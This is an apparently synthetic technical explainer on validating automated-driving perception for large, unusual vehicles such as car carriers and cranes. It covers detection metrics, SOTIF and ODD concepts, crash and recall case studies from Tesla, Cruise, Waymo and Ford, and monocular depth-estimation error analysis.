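# Validating perception for unrecognised large obstacles: car carriers, cranes and other unusual vehicles

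## How a driving system detects obstacles, and what counts as a miss

Validating perception for unrecognised large obstacles means showing, before a driving system goes into use, that it will detect very large objects that don't look like ordinary traffic. Detection is the job of the perception system, the sensors and software that turn raw measurements into a list of objects and free space for the driving software. The recordings engineers use to train and test perception systems are full of ordinary cars but contain far fewer mobile cranes and car carriers (trucks or trailers that transport several cars, often on two open decks). Size alone does not guarantee detection, since driving systems have hit trailers and buses, which are much larger than the cars they detect reliably.

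Suppose a car carrier has stopped broadside across one lane of a motorway. A car under automated control is approaching in that lane at 130 km/h, about 36 metres per second.

### From sensor data to the brakes

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how cameras, radar and lidar usually feed algorithms, most of them machine-learned, which produce a model of the surroundings, typically a list of objects. A camera outputs a grid of pixel colours. Lidar sends out laser pulses and outputs the points in space that reflected them, while radar outputs reflections with a distance and a relative speed. At this stage, nothing in the data marks which pixels belong to the carrier and which belong to the sky behind it.

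Detection takes these numbers, finds regions that probably contain an object, and draws a box around each. Classification assigns each box a category, such as car, truck or pedestrian. A single neural network often does both jobs. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman call the two together "object detection" and distinguish it from semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel without grouping the pixels into objects. For the carrier, the right output would be one long box, the label "truck" and a confidence score.

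Tracking links boxes from successive frames that seem to belong to the same object, and adds speed and heading. It usually drops a box that appears only briefly, because such boxes are mostly noise. This filter can also drop a real truck that the detector finds only now and then. Sensor fusion combines evidence from camera, radar and lidar into one estimate. Some designs merge raw data before detection, while others merge finished tracks. In both, when lidar data support the presence of an object such as a car carrier and camera data do not, the fusion rule determines whether the system keeps the object.

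The list then goes to prediction and planning. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) specifies a motorway planner that receives each object's class, position, velocity and heading every 50 milliseconds, with a prediction of its movement over the next six seconds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 1.8 metres between updates and about 217 metres in six seconds. The planner computes a trajectory, and a controller converts it into braking and steering commands. A stationary carrier's movement is easy to predict, and the car should stop, or change lanes if there is room.

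Conrad and Schildbach assume that the object list is complete. That is reasonable in a study of planning, but a perception team cannot take it for granted. Their planner works from fused results and cannot check them against pixels or lidar points. If the carrier is missing from the list and nothing else marks the space as occupied, the planner treats the lane as free and selects a trajectory straight ahead at 130 km/h.

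### Counting errors

A miss, or false negative, is a real obstacle that the system does not report, or reports too late to act on. Late reports matter a good deal at motorway speed because stopping from 130 km/h takes about 81 metres, not counting any delay in the system. That figure assumes braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If the system first reports the carrier at 60 metres, the car still hits it at roughly 67 km/h.

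A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an obstacle that is absent or harmless, such as a bridge overhead. False alarms can also cause crashes, since a car that brakes hard for a bridge may be hit from behind. Engineers therefore cannot solve the problem of misses by making the system report everything as an obstacle.

Two ratios describe the balance. Recall is the share of real objects that the system reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Both need ground truth, the reference labels against which a tester scores the output. Suppose a test recording contains five trucks, one of them a car carrier, and the detector produces six reports, sorted here by confidence:

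| Report | Confidence | Matches a real truck? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 5 | 0.50 | no | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 6 | 0.30 | yes | 4/6 = 67% | 4/5 = 80% |

The developers have to choose a confidence threshold. At 0.6 the system passes on four reports, one of them false, and misses two trucks. At 0.2 it finds one of those two and adds a second false alarm. Average precision (AP) condenses the whole table into one score. In its simplest form, one takes the precision at each correct report, adds these up and divides by the number of real trucks: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 5, or 68%. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve, and many then average AP over all classes.)

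The car carrier is the truck that no report matches. It adds zero to the sum, and a reader can't tell from the 68% figure which truck was missed. In a larger test with 1,000 trucks, two of them car carriers, missing both would lower recall by 0.2 percentage points.

The "yes" and "no" in the table depend on the rule chosen for deciding when a reported box matches a real one. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Hoss and colleagues give two typical conditions for a match: an IoU of at least 50%, or a distance of at most 2 metres between the box centres.

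These rules can give odd results for long vehicles. If a detector reports exactly the rear 11 metres of a carrier 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, the IoU is 55% and the benchmark scores a hit, even though the report leaves out nine metres of truck. The centres lie 4.5 metres apart, so under the distance rule the same report counts as both a miss and a false alarm. If the detector reports only one of the cars on the lower deck, the IoU falls to about 16% and the benchmark scores a miss, even though a vehicle that stopped for that car would be safe. Hoss and colleagues note more generally that a fixed threshold is unlikely to give intuitive matches in all circumstances.

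Misses can be counted per frame or per encounter, where an encounter is one continuous meeting with one object. At one update every 50 milliseconds, an approach from 200 metres at a steady 130 km/h is a single encounter that fills about 110 frames. A system that detects a car carrier only in the last 30 of those frames has still failed.

Benchmark scores are still useful for ranking algorithms, which is what they were built to do. Hoss and colleagues object to using them as safety evidence because most of them measure average similarity to a reference dataset. The one exception they found, the planning KL-divergence, scores a perception error by its effect on the planner. It would have ranked submissions to nuScenes, a public driving dataset, significantly differently from the AP-based score. Presumably much of the difference comes from errors that lower the AP-based score a lot but are harmless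 on the road, or the reverse.

### Closed-set detection

A closed-set detector can report only the object classes it was trained on. *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out the problem formally. The training data carry labels for a set of known categories, but the road also contains objects from other categories. During training, an unlabelled object counts as background, like a hedge or the road surface, which pushes the network towards not reporting such objects.

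The sensors can record a truck while the object list stays empty. The network scores candidate regions of the image against its list of classes, and the software discards any region where no score passes the threshold. The planner then receives no object there, just as it would if the road were empty, because a closed-set detector has no way to report "something large, type unclear". Thousands of pixels and hundreds of lidar points may lie on the truck, but they reach the planner only if some other component uses them. Removing the class names is a partial answer at best, since He et al. found that detectors trained only to separate objects from background also overfit to the labelled kinds.

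A crane may have no class of its own in the training data, while a car carrier is usually labelled "truck" or "trailer" but is difficult because it looks little like the other vehicles in that class. Yatbaz and colleagues identify inputs unlike anything in the training data as a cause of failure specific to learned perception, separate from hardware malfunctions or bad weather. A long list of classes is therefore little reassurance, because detection depends on how many car carriers were included under the label "truck", and in what states.

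### Why car carriers and cranes are awkward

Published detection figures specifically for car carriers and cranes are scarce. The nearest measured categories are trailers, buses, trucks and construction vehicles. None of these is equivalent, so the analysis below relies on reasoning from shape.

An empty car carrier is an open frame of rails, posts and ramps. A camera records road and sky through it, and many laser pulses pass through the gaps and return from whatever lies behind. When the carrier is loaded, most of its visible surface is cars. Some face backwards, some are tilted, and the upper row sits well above the roof of an ordinary car. A detector trained on traffic may correctly report several separate cars. The automated vehicle brakes if the detector locates the lower row correctly, but if it detects only the upper row, a filter meant to suppress bridges and signs could discard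 the reports.

A crane's boom can reach well beyond the chassis at about windscreen height, so a car's bumper would pass under it and the boom could hit the occupants. Because the ground below is clear, a system that looks for obstacles on the ground is likely to miss the boom. Booms also make the ground truth less reliable. If annotators box only the chassis, a detector that ignores the boom can still get a perfect score, but a box around the whole machine is mostly empty space.

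A car carrier's appearance also varies. It may be empty, half full or full, with its ramps up or down, and its tractor may stand at an angle to the trailer. Even without the tractor's angle, three load states, two ramp positions, eight viewing directions and three kinds of light make 144 combinations for a single model. Ordinary driving yields few examples of any one combination.

### Who supervises, and under what conditions

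How much a miss matters depends on whether a human is watching. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US road-safety regulator, places driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. The system steers, controls speed or does both, and the human driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page reports that millions of vehicles already have Level 2 systems. Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the system performs the entire driving task but a human must be ready to take over on request. The people on board are passengers at Level 4, which works within limited domains, and at Level 5, which works everywhere.

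Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision, falls outside SAE International's levels of driving automation. An earlier edition of the engineering society's taxonomy excluded it by name. However, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) makes the automated system itself responsible for avoiding crashes in Level 3 to 5 vehicles. An attentive driver may brake for a car carrier that a driver-assistance system misses, but nobody will do so in a Level 4 vehicle.

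The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a driving system is designed for. Conrad and Schildbach's sample ODD covers German motorways with asphalt or concrete surfaces, no pedestrians or bicycles, all vehicles driving forwards, and speeds up to 130 km/h. It sets no limit on how long, tall or open another vehicle may be, so the stationary carrier falls inside this ODD, though a carrier reversing across the lane would fall outside it. ISO (2023), the international standards body, acknowledges in its standard 34503 that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that occurs where a system drives. It therefore calls for objective boundaries and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves them.

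Regulators are starting to demand such descriptions. A United Nations forum approved global rules for automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists other road users among the elements the draft required in an ODD. One of the legal texts, draft Regulation No. 185, is still pending and counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object (United Nations notification, 2026).

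ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by insufficient specification or performance. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed sensor or a software defect. If a car drives into a car carrier while every camera is working and all the software is running as written, the hazard falls under SOTIF. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as inattention by drivers using Level 2 systems, so a driver-assistance team cannot rely on the driver alone to avoid the carrier.

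SOTIF classifies scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. A loaded carrier seen from behind, which the system has detected repeatedly in tests, is known and safe. An empty one standing broadside at dusk, which the system missed on the test track, is known and hazardous until the team improves the system or excludes the situation from its ODD. A crane on the verge with its boom across the lane may remain unknown until someone thinks of it or encounters it, whether or not the system would handle it safely. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises what ISO 21448 requires: specific tests for the known hazardous scenarios, evidence that the remaining risk from the unknown ones meets a stated acceptance criterion, and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road.

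## Crashes and recalls: which stage failed

A driving system that hits a large vehicle may never have detected it, may have detected it and then lost it, or may have tracked it well but misjudged where it was going. The collision alone doesn't show which failure occurred, and a validation team needs to know because each requires different tests. Extra trailer images may help a detector that misses trailers, but they won't help a planner that receives the wrong predicted path for a trailer.

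Investigators locate the failed stage by tracing the object from the sensors towards the brakes until they find where the system's record first differs from what happened on the road. They compare the camera images with the object list, the object list with the fused tracks, and so on through prediction and planning to the brake command. They also have to check whether the manufacturer intended the function to react to such an object. Logs often have gaps, and then investigators can only narrow the fault to somewhere between two stages.

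### A crossing trailer at Delray Beach

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* in January 2020. The report covers a crash on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019.

A Tesla Model 3 was travelling south in the right-hand lane at 69 mph (111 km/h), 14 mph above the limit, when a truck pulling an empty 53-foot semitrailer came out of a farm driveway on the car's right. The truck slowed at the stop sign but didn't stop, then began crossing the southbound lanes at about 11 mph to turn left. The trailer's lower edge was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint and went underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. Neither the driver nor the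 car had braked or steered to avoid the trailer.

The driver had switched on adaptive cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and steering assistance 2.4 seconds later. Together these make up Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The cruise control registered no vehicle ahead in the lane, so it held 69 mph until the impact. The separate collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) functions did not activate.

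It was still dark, with a little light in the sky and no street lamps, but the air was clear and the trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge. The car's forward camera recorded the truck crossing, but Tesla told the NTSB that its vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat. The AEB could brake only if a camera detection matched the radar data, and none did. Tesla added that a complex or unusual shape can delay or prevent a vehicle's classification as a target or threat. It also said that it had not designed the warning and AEB functions to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

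Detection and tracking therefore failed at least part of the time, and fusion never had matching camera and radar data to combine. The NTSB does not report whether the radar detected the trailer and the software filtered it out, or whether the radar returned nothing useful. Given what Tesla said about crossing traffic, even a steady camera track with a radar match might not have stopped the car, so repairing only the detector might not prevent the same crash.

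The system also had very little time. By impact, roughly 42 feet (13 metres) of truck had already passed in front of the car. At a steady 11 mph that takes about 2.6 seconds, in which the car covered some 80 metres. Stopping from 69 mph takes about 60 metres at the hard braking rate assumed earlier, so a system that waited until the truck was in the lane would have had about two-thirds of a second to detect it, classify it, match it with the radar and apply the brakes. At that range, a shape that delays classification is as dangerous as one that prevents it. A system that tracked the truck as it approached the edge of the road would have had longer, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

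Tesla's remark about unusual shapes needs some care, because this trailer was an ordinary one. Heavy trucks made up 6.4 percent of the 25,500 vehicles that used the road each day, or about 1,600, and the farm's guards estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles passed their gate daily. The viewing angle may have been unusual. A car in traffic mostly approaches trailers from behind, where they appear as tall rectangles with wheels at the bottom, and seldom from the side, where they appear as long walls with open space underneath. An open-deck car carrier standing across the lane would be unusual in both shape and viewing angle.

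### Williston, and the problem of two explanations

Nearly three years earlier, a Tesla Model S had driven under another crossing trailer, near Williston, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that the crash happened at 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, in clear weather, with the sun high and behind the car. The truck turned left across the car's side of a divided highway. The Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), lost its roof and continued for about 910 feet. Its driver died. The line of sight was 1,132 feet (345 metres), which gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Darkness and a late view therefore can't explain the crash.

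Nothing in the 53 recorded variables that Tesla retrieved for the investigators indicates that the system identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times on the trip, so it was evidently working, but it detected none in the last 95 seconds. The camera images recovered from the car were from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody could check how the trailer appeared in the detector's input. The fault can therefore only be placed somewhere between sensing and fusion.

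The Model S's cruise control could brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar also detected it. The data show no such detection. This kind of rule does not require the correct label, but it still requires both sensors to report something.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation into the Tesla in June 2016 and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. According to the NTSB, NHTSA track-tested the Tesla and a Mercedes C300. The Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither car responded effectively to a target vehicle crossing its path. None of the manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed AEB systems through model year 2016 to brake for crossing traffic. Because the car was working as designed when it failed to brake, the failure is a SOTIF hazard.

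Those track results also make the two Florida crashes harder to interpret, because both involved a trailer that was moving across the lane. If the systems of the time failed to respond to crossing vehicles in general, the trailer's size and shape may have mattered less than they seem to. A test programme can separate the two explanations by running an ordinary car across the lane, then a trailer along it, and finally a trailer across it.

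### The drivers

The NTSB gave much the same probable cause for both crashes. In each, the truck driver failed to yield, and the car driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. At Delray Beach, the truck driver said he thought an approaching car had flashed its lights to let him cross. The Tesla's data showed that its headlights stayed on low beam for at least 45 seconds before the crash. At Williston, a blood test showed that the truck driver had used marijuana, but investigators could not determine whether it had impaired him.

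The Williston car driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the system detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. It displayed seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. He last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, to raise the set speed. At Delray Beach, the system detected no hands on the wheel for the final 7.7 seconds but gave no warning, because at 69 mph it would have given the first one only after about 25 seconds without detecting hands.

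Neither probable-cause statement mentions the undetected trailer. The contributing factors concern Autopilot's design, which let the drivers disengage from driving, and, at Delray Beach, Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers do so. Someone looking for perception failures also has to read the technical sections. The findings on the drivers still matter for perception because a Level 2 team relies on the driver to notice obstacles the system misses. If drivers look away more when the system is on, a safety calculation that multiplies the chance of a missed obstacle by the chance that drivers look away without it will underestimate the risk.

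### Detected but mispredicted

In two robotaxi collisions, a later stage failed. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco, at about 10 mph according to The Robot Report. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the form manufacturers use to notify NHTSA of a recall, describes the sequence of events.

The system perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the robotaxi's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and shortly afterwards the bus began to slow down. The system kept estimating that the hidden front section was moving forward in traffic and that the rear section would move with it, so the robotaxi braked too late.

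Both assumptions behind that estimate are sensible. A tracker should keep a hidden object for a while, because a cyclist who passes behind a van is still there, and the two hinged sections of a bus travel together. But once the front section was out of view, no measurement could correct its estimated speed. The software evidently gave that estimate more weight than its measurements of the rear section, which was in plain sight and slowing. Cruise does not explain why, and entered "NR" (not reported) in the field for the cause.

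To see the effect of such a delay, suppose a car is following a bus at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with a gap of 10 metres, and the bus brakes to a stop. If both brake equally hard, each second the car waits before braking uses up 10 metres of the gap, so a delay of more than one second ends in a collision. This would happen even if the detector drew a perfect box around the rear of the bus in every frame and so got a perfect score on an average-precision benchmark.

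In the other case, on 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so the pickup trailed at a constant angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind in that lane touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

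Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's motion. Waymo does not publish the predicted path, but the mismatch could have misled the software because a vehicle on its own wheels normally travels in the direction it points (or straight back, in reverse), and a trailer normally settles in line behind whatever is pulling it. The pickup did neither. Suppose it was moving at 10 metres per second, turned 20 degrees from its direction of travel. Software that predicted motion along the pickup's own axis would place it nearly 7 metres to the side after two seconds, almost two lanes away. The planner would then treat the lane as about to clear, even though the pickup would remain in it.

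Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, and it probably was, but it still led to two collisions within minutes because both cars ran the same kind of software and the tow truck kept driving. Human drivers who encounter the same odd object make partly different mistakes, whereas every robotaxi with the affected software shares the same fault. This recall covered 444 vehicles.

Car carriers combine features of both cases. The trailer can hide its tractor from a car behind, as the rear of the bus hid the front. If the detector reports the carried cars separately, prediction receives a cluster of vehicles that all move with the carrier, whichever way each one faces. A mobile crane's upper structure and boom can swing out of line with the chassis, so the direction its largest part points is a poor guide to where the crane will go. Checking only whether the system detected the vehicle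 would not reveal these errors, so tests also have to compare the vehicle's predicted path with its actual path.

### Stationary vehicles at motorway speed

A system can also detect an object and disregard it by design. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two night-time crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in its hands-free mode. The vehicles they hit were an ordinary SUV and saloon, but the design choices the investigations revealed would apply to a truck as well.

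Ford designed its adaptive cruise control so that above 65 mph (105 km/h) it does not slow down for a detected vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments. Such false alarms become more likely at long range, and a car at high speed has to start braking at long range. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph rule.

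That leaves AEB, which in the Ford required high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. Ford's representatives said they would not expect current AEB systems of this kind to be confident enough to brake for a stationary target in conditions like those of the two crashes. If the car approaching the stopped car carrier at 130 km/h (81 mph) in the earlier example had a cruise control rule like Ford's, its cruise control would not help, however good the detector, and braking would depend on AEB and the driver.

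In San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the centre lane. The airbag module recorded that automatic emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested braking. But the module that should have stored the detections and their confidence levels recorded nothing of the crash, possibly because it lost power. It is therefore unknown whether the car failed to detect the Honda or detected it without enough confidence to act.

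The log from the Philadelphia crash, where a Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph, is more informative. Two seconds before the impact, the fused camera and radar data listed a lead vehicle 71 metres ahead and 4.65 metres to the side, labelled as moving, with a detection confidence of zero. The Mach-E was doing 71 mph at that point, so the Elantra was about 64 metres away and directly in its path. The log gives a time to collision of 7.3 seconds for the listed vehicle, which implies a closing speed of about 10 metres per second, but the Mach-E was closing on the Elantra at nearly 32. The listed vehicle was therefore almost certainly not the Elantra, and was probably moving in a neighbouring lane. The detector may have missed the Elantra, or a later step may have selected the wrong target.

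In both cases a driver just ahead had seen the obstacle and steered around it. The Mach-E driver in San Antonio spent at most 0.4 of the last 5 seconds looking at the road. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. This time the NTSB included the technology in a probable-cause statement, listing the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. WardsAuto reported that NHTSA's defects office has also opened an inquiry.

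### Limits of the records

None of these cases involves a car carrier or a crane. They are also a poor basis for estimating failure rates, because the investigation files do not record how many crossing trailers the fleet had encountered. One collision in a hundred encounters would imply a much higher rate than one in a million. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automated systems switched on. A validation team would also need to know how many of those miles included a trailer across the lane.

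Crash reporting is also uneven. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators. Ford's data link did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. The NTSB found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information, and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive. A manufacturer with poor data links can therefore look safer than one that learns of even minor crashes.

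Recalls depend partly on a company's willingness to file. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a longer version of its account of the bus collision, describes the filing as voluntary and made for transparency. Waymo also called its towed-pickup recall voluntary, although it filed after several discussions with NHTSA. Comparing companies by their number of recalls would penalise those that file readily. Failures that don't cause a collision are even harder to count. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), about its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses, lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so a search of crash reports alone would have missed these failures.

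Most of the technical detail comes from the manufacturers. After Williston, only Tesla could retrieve and interpret the car's data, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. What is known about the camera and radar at Delray Beach also comes from Tesla. Waymo and Cruise both left the cause field of their recall forms unreported. Both say their updates fixed the problem, and Waymo says it rigorously tested its fix, but neither describes the tests. An outsider can't tell whether Cruise changed how its software handles every hidden section of a jointed vehicle or only the pattern seen with that bus.

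With those reservations, the table below places each failure as narrowly as the evidence allows.

| Case | Object | Failed stage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Semitrailer crossing in daylight | Between sensing and fusion; AEB not meant for crossing traffic | Earlier hands-off warnings, and a lockout after repeated ones |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Semitrailer crossing before dawn | Detection and tracking, then fusion; AEB not meant for crossing traffic | None reported by the NTSB; earlier recommendations to Tesla still open in 2020 |
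| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Articulated bus with its front section hidden | Prediction | Software update to 300 vehicles, two days later |
| Waymo, Phoenix, 2023 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Prediction | Software update to 444 vehicles, begun nine days later |
| BlueCruise, San Antonio, 2024 | Stationary SUV | Detection or the decision to brake; key log missing | NTSB recommendations to Ford: AEB always on with BlueCruise, tighter speed control, better driver monitoring |
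| BlueCruise, Philadelphia, 2024 | Stationary car | Detection, fusion or choice of target | The same recommendations |

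## Why cameras, radar and lidar miss unusual large vehicles

Crash investigators can sometimes show that a car failed to detect a trailer, but they rarely have the data to explain why. Researchers with a public dataset can look for the cause more easily, by rerunning a detector on the same images and changing one thing at a time. Most of their work on large vehicles concerns cameras, and it suggests that distance estimation is the weakest step. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, but radar has trouble telling a stopped truck from a bridge, and lidar gets few returns from an open frame.

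### Too few examples

Camera detectors learn from labelled images, and large vehicles make up a small share of the labels. *SeaBird* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies why these detectors do worse on large objects than on cars. Its supplement puts the ratio of large objects to all others in nuScenes, the public driving dataset, at about 1 to 21. Trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles all count as large, so car carriers and cranes can be only a fraction of that group.

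Unusual large vehicles don't always have a class of their own. The detector in *Foundation4D* (2026) has 12 classes, including heavy truck, trailer, trolley bus and "other vehicle", but no crane or car carrier. Its "protruding object" class might suit a crane's boom if annotators used it that way. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), a motorway dataset recorded from a semi-truck, started with 85 classes and merged them into 9. Merging gives a network more examples of each class, but the class score then doesn't show how well the network detects the rarest vehicles.

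Kumar and colleagues doubted that a shortage of images fully explained the problem, or that collecting more would solve it, so they looked for a dataset where large objects were common.

### Judging distance from one image

A camera records the direction of each point but not how far away it is. A detector that works from a single image has to infer distance, and many do so from apparent size:

distance = f × H / h

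Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the object's real height and h is its height in the image. The network measures h and estimates H from the object's appearance.

When a camera system estimates distance from a vehicle's height in the image, a one-pixel error matters less for a taller vehicle. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a truck 4 metres tall and 100 metres away is 80 pixels high, and a one-pixel error shifts the distance estimate by about 1.3 metres. For a car 1.5 metres tall at the same distance, the same error shifts it by about 3.4 metres. Park, Xiong and colleagues note more generally in *Modeling and Learning Multiple Hypotheses for Monocular 3D Object Detection* that a one-pixel change can correspond to a wide range of depths.

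The advantage disappears if the network gets the height H wrong, which is more likely with a vehicle that is rare in its training data. If the frame of an empty car carrier is 2.5 metres tall and the network classifies it as a 4-metre truck, the estimated distance is too large by a factor of 4 / 2.5, or 1.6. A carrier 80 metres away appears to be at 128 metres. At 130 km/h, the car needs about 80 metres to stop, so the planner calculates that it has 48 metres to spare when it has almost none.

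Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, found another error in the formula, one that persists even when f, H and h are all correct. The height of a box in the image depends on the vehicle's nearest corner, so the formula gives the distance to that corner. Benchmarks score the distance to the centre. The gap is

Δ = (L/2) × |sin γ| + (W/2) × |cos γ|

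where L is the vehicle's length, W its width and γ the angle at which it stands, with 0° meaning broadside to the camera. For a carrier 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, the gap is 1.25 metres broadside and 10 metres when the carrier is seen from directly behind. For a car 4.5 metres long seen from behind, it is 2.25 metres.

Adding Δ back corrects the distance, provided the network estimates the vehicle's size and angle correctly. This error is much less dangerous than a wrong height. The nearest corner is the part the car would hit, so a system that treats it as the centre places the carrier closer than it is and brakes early. Benchmarks penalise overestimates and underestimates of distance equally.

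### What SeaBird measured

Kumar and colleagues tested six single-camera detectors on KITTI-360, a dataset they describe as nearly balanced. It has about one large object for every two others, compared with one for every 21 in nuScenes. The scores below are average precision (AP) on the validation images, at two thresholds for how much the reported box must overlap the true one. The results treat "large" as a single category, and its scores are not detection rates for trucks.

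| Detector | Large, 25% overlap | Cars, 25% overlap | Large, 50% overlap | Cars, 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six existing detectors (range) | 0–5.6% | 27–51% | 0–0.9% | 23–45% |
| SeaBird on Image2Maps, without dice loss | 26.3% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 45.1% |
| SeaBird on Image2Maps, with dice loss | 35.8% | 52.2% | 8.7% | 43.2% |
| SeaBird on PanopticBEV, without dice loss | 29.7% | 53.9% | 7.6% | 45.4% |
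| SeaBird on PanopticBEV, with dice loss | 37.2% | 52.5% | 13.2% | 42.5% |

The six existing detectors work in the camera's view. SeaBird first converts the image into a bird's-eye view, a map of the scene from above, and marks the areas that objects cover (segmentation). It then predicts boxes from that map. Kumar and colleagues also added a detector to Image2Maps and PanopticBEV, two earlier networks for making such maps.

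They attribute the low scores to the loss function, the formula that turns a network's error into a number during training. Training adjusts the network's weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as the error changes. If the error contains random noise, so does the gradient, and the weights end up scattered around their best values. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared distance between the trained weights and the best ones is c₁ × Var(ε) + c₂, where ε is the gradient and the two constants don't depend on the loss. A loss with a lower gradient variance therefore gives better weights on average.

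Here η is the depth error, σ is its standard deviation and ℓ is the object's length. The L1 loss is |η|, so its gradient is always +1 or −1 and has a variance of 1. The L2 loss is η²/2, so its gradient is η, which has a variance of σ².

The dice loss scores how well the predicted and true objects overlap on the map. Two segments of length ℓ, shifted by η, share a length of ℓ − |η|, so the loss is

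1 − 2(ℓ − |η|) / 2ℓ = |η| / ℓ

If the shift exceeds ℓ the segments no longer touch, and the loss stays at 1. The gradient is therefore ±1/ℓ for errors smaller than the object and zero for larger ones. Its variance is 1/ℓ² times the probability that the error is smaller than ℓ, and for normally distributed noise that probability is erf(ℓ / (√2 σ)). With 1 metre of depth noise, the three losses compare as follows:

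| Loss | Gradient variance | Length 4 m | Length 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | σ² | 1 | 1 |
| Dice | (1/ℓ²) × erf(ℓ / (√2 σ)) | 0.0625 | 0.0069 |

The dice loss has 1/16 of the variance of the other losses for a car and 1/144 for a 12-metre trailer. It has the lowest variance once the noise exceeds about 0.3 metres for the car or 0.1 metres for the trailer.

The proof assumes a one-layer linear network, a single class of object, a correctly predicted length and no errors except in depth. It also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and unrelated to the image. Kumar and colleagues checked the noise distribution on two real detectors and found depth errors close to a normal distribution, but they tested only cars.

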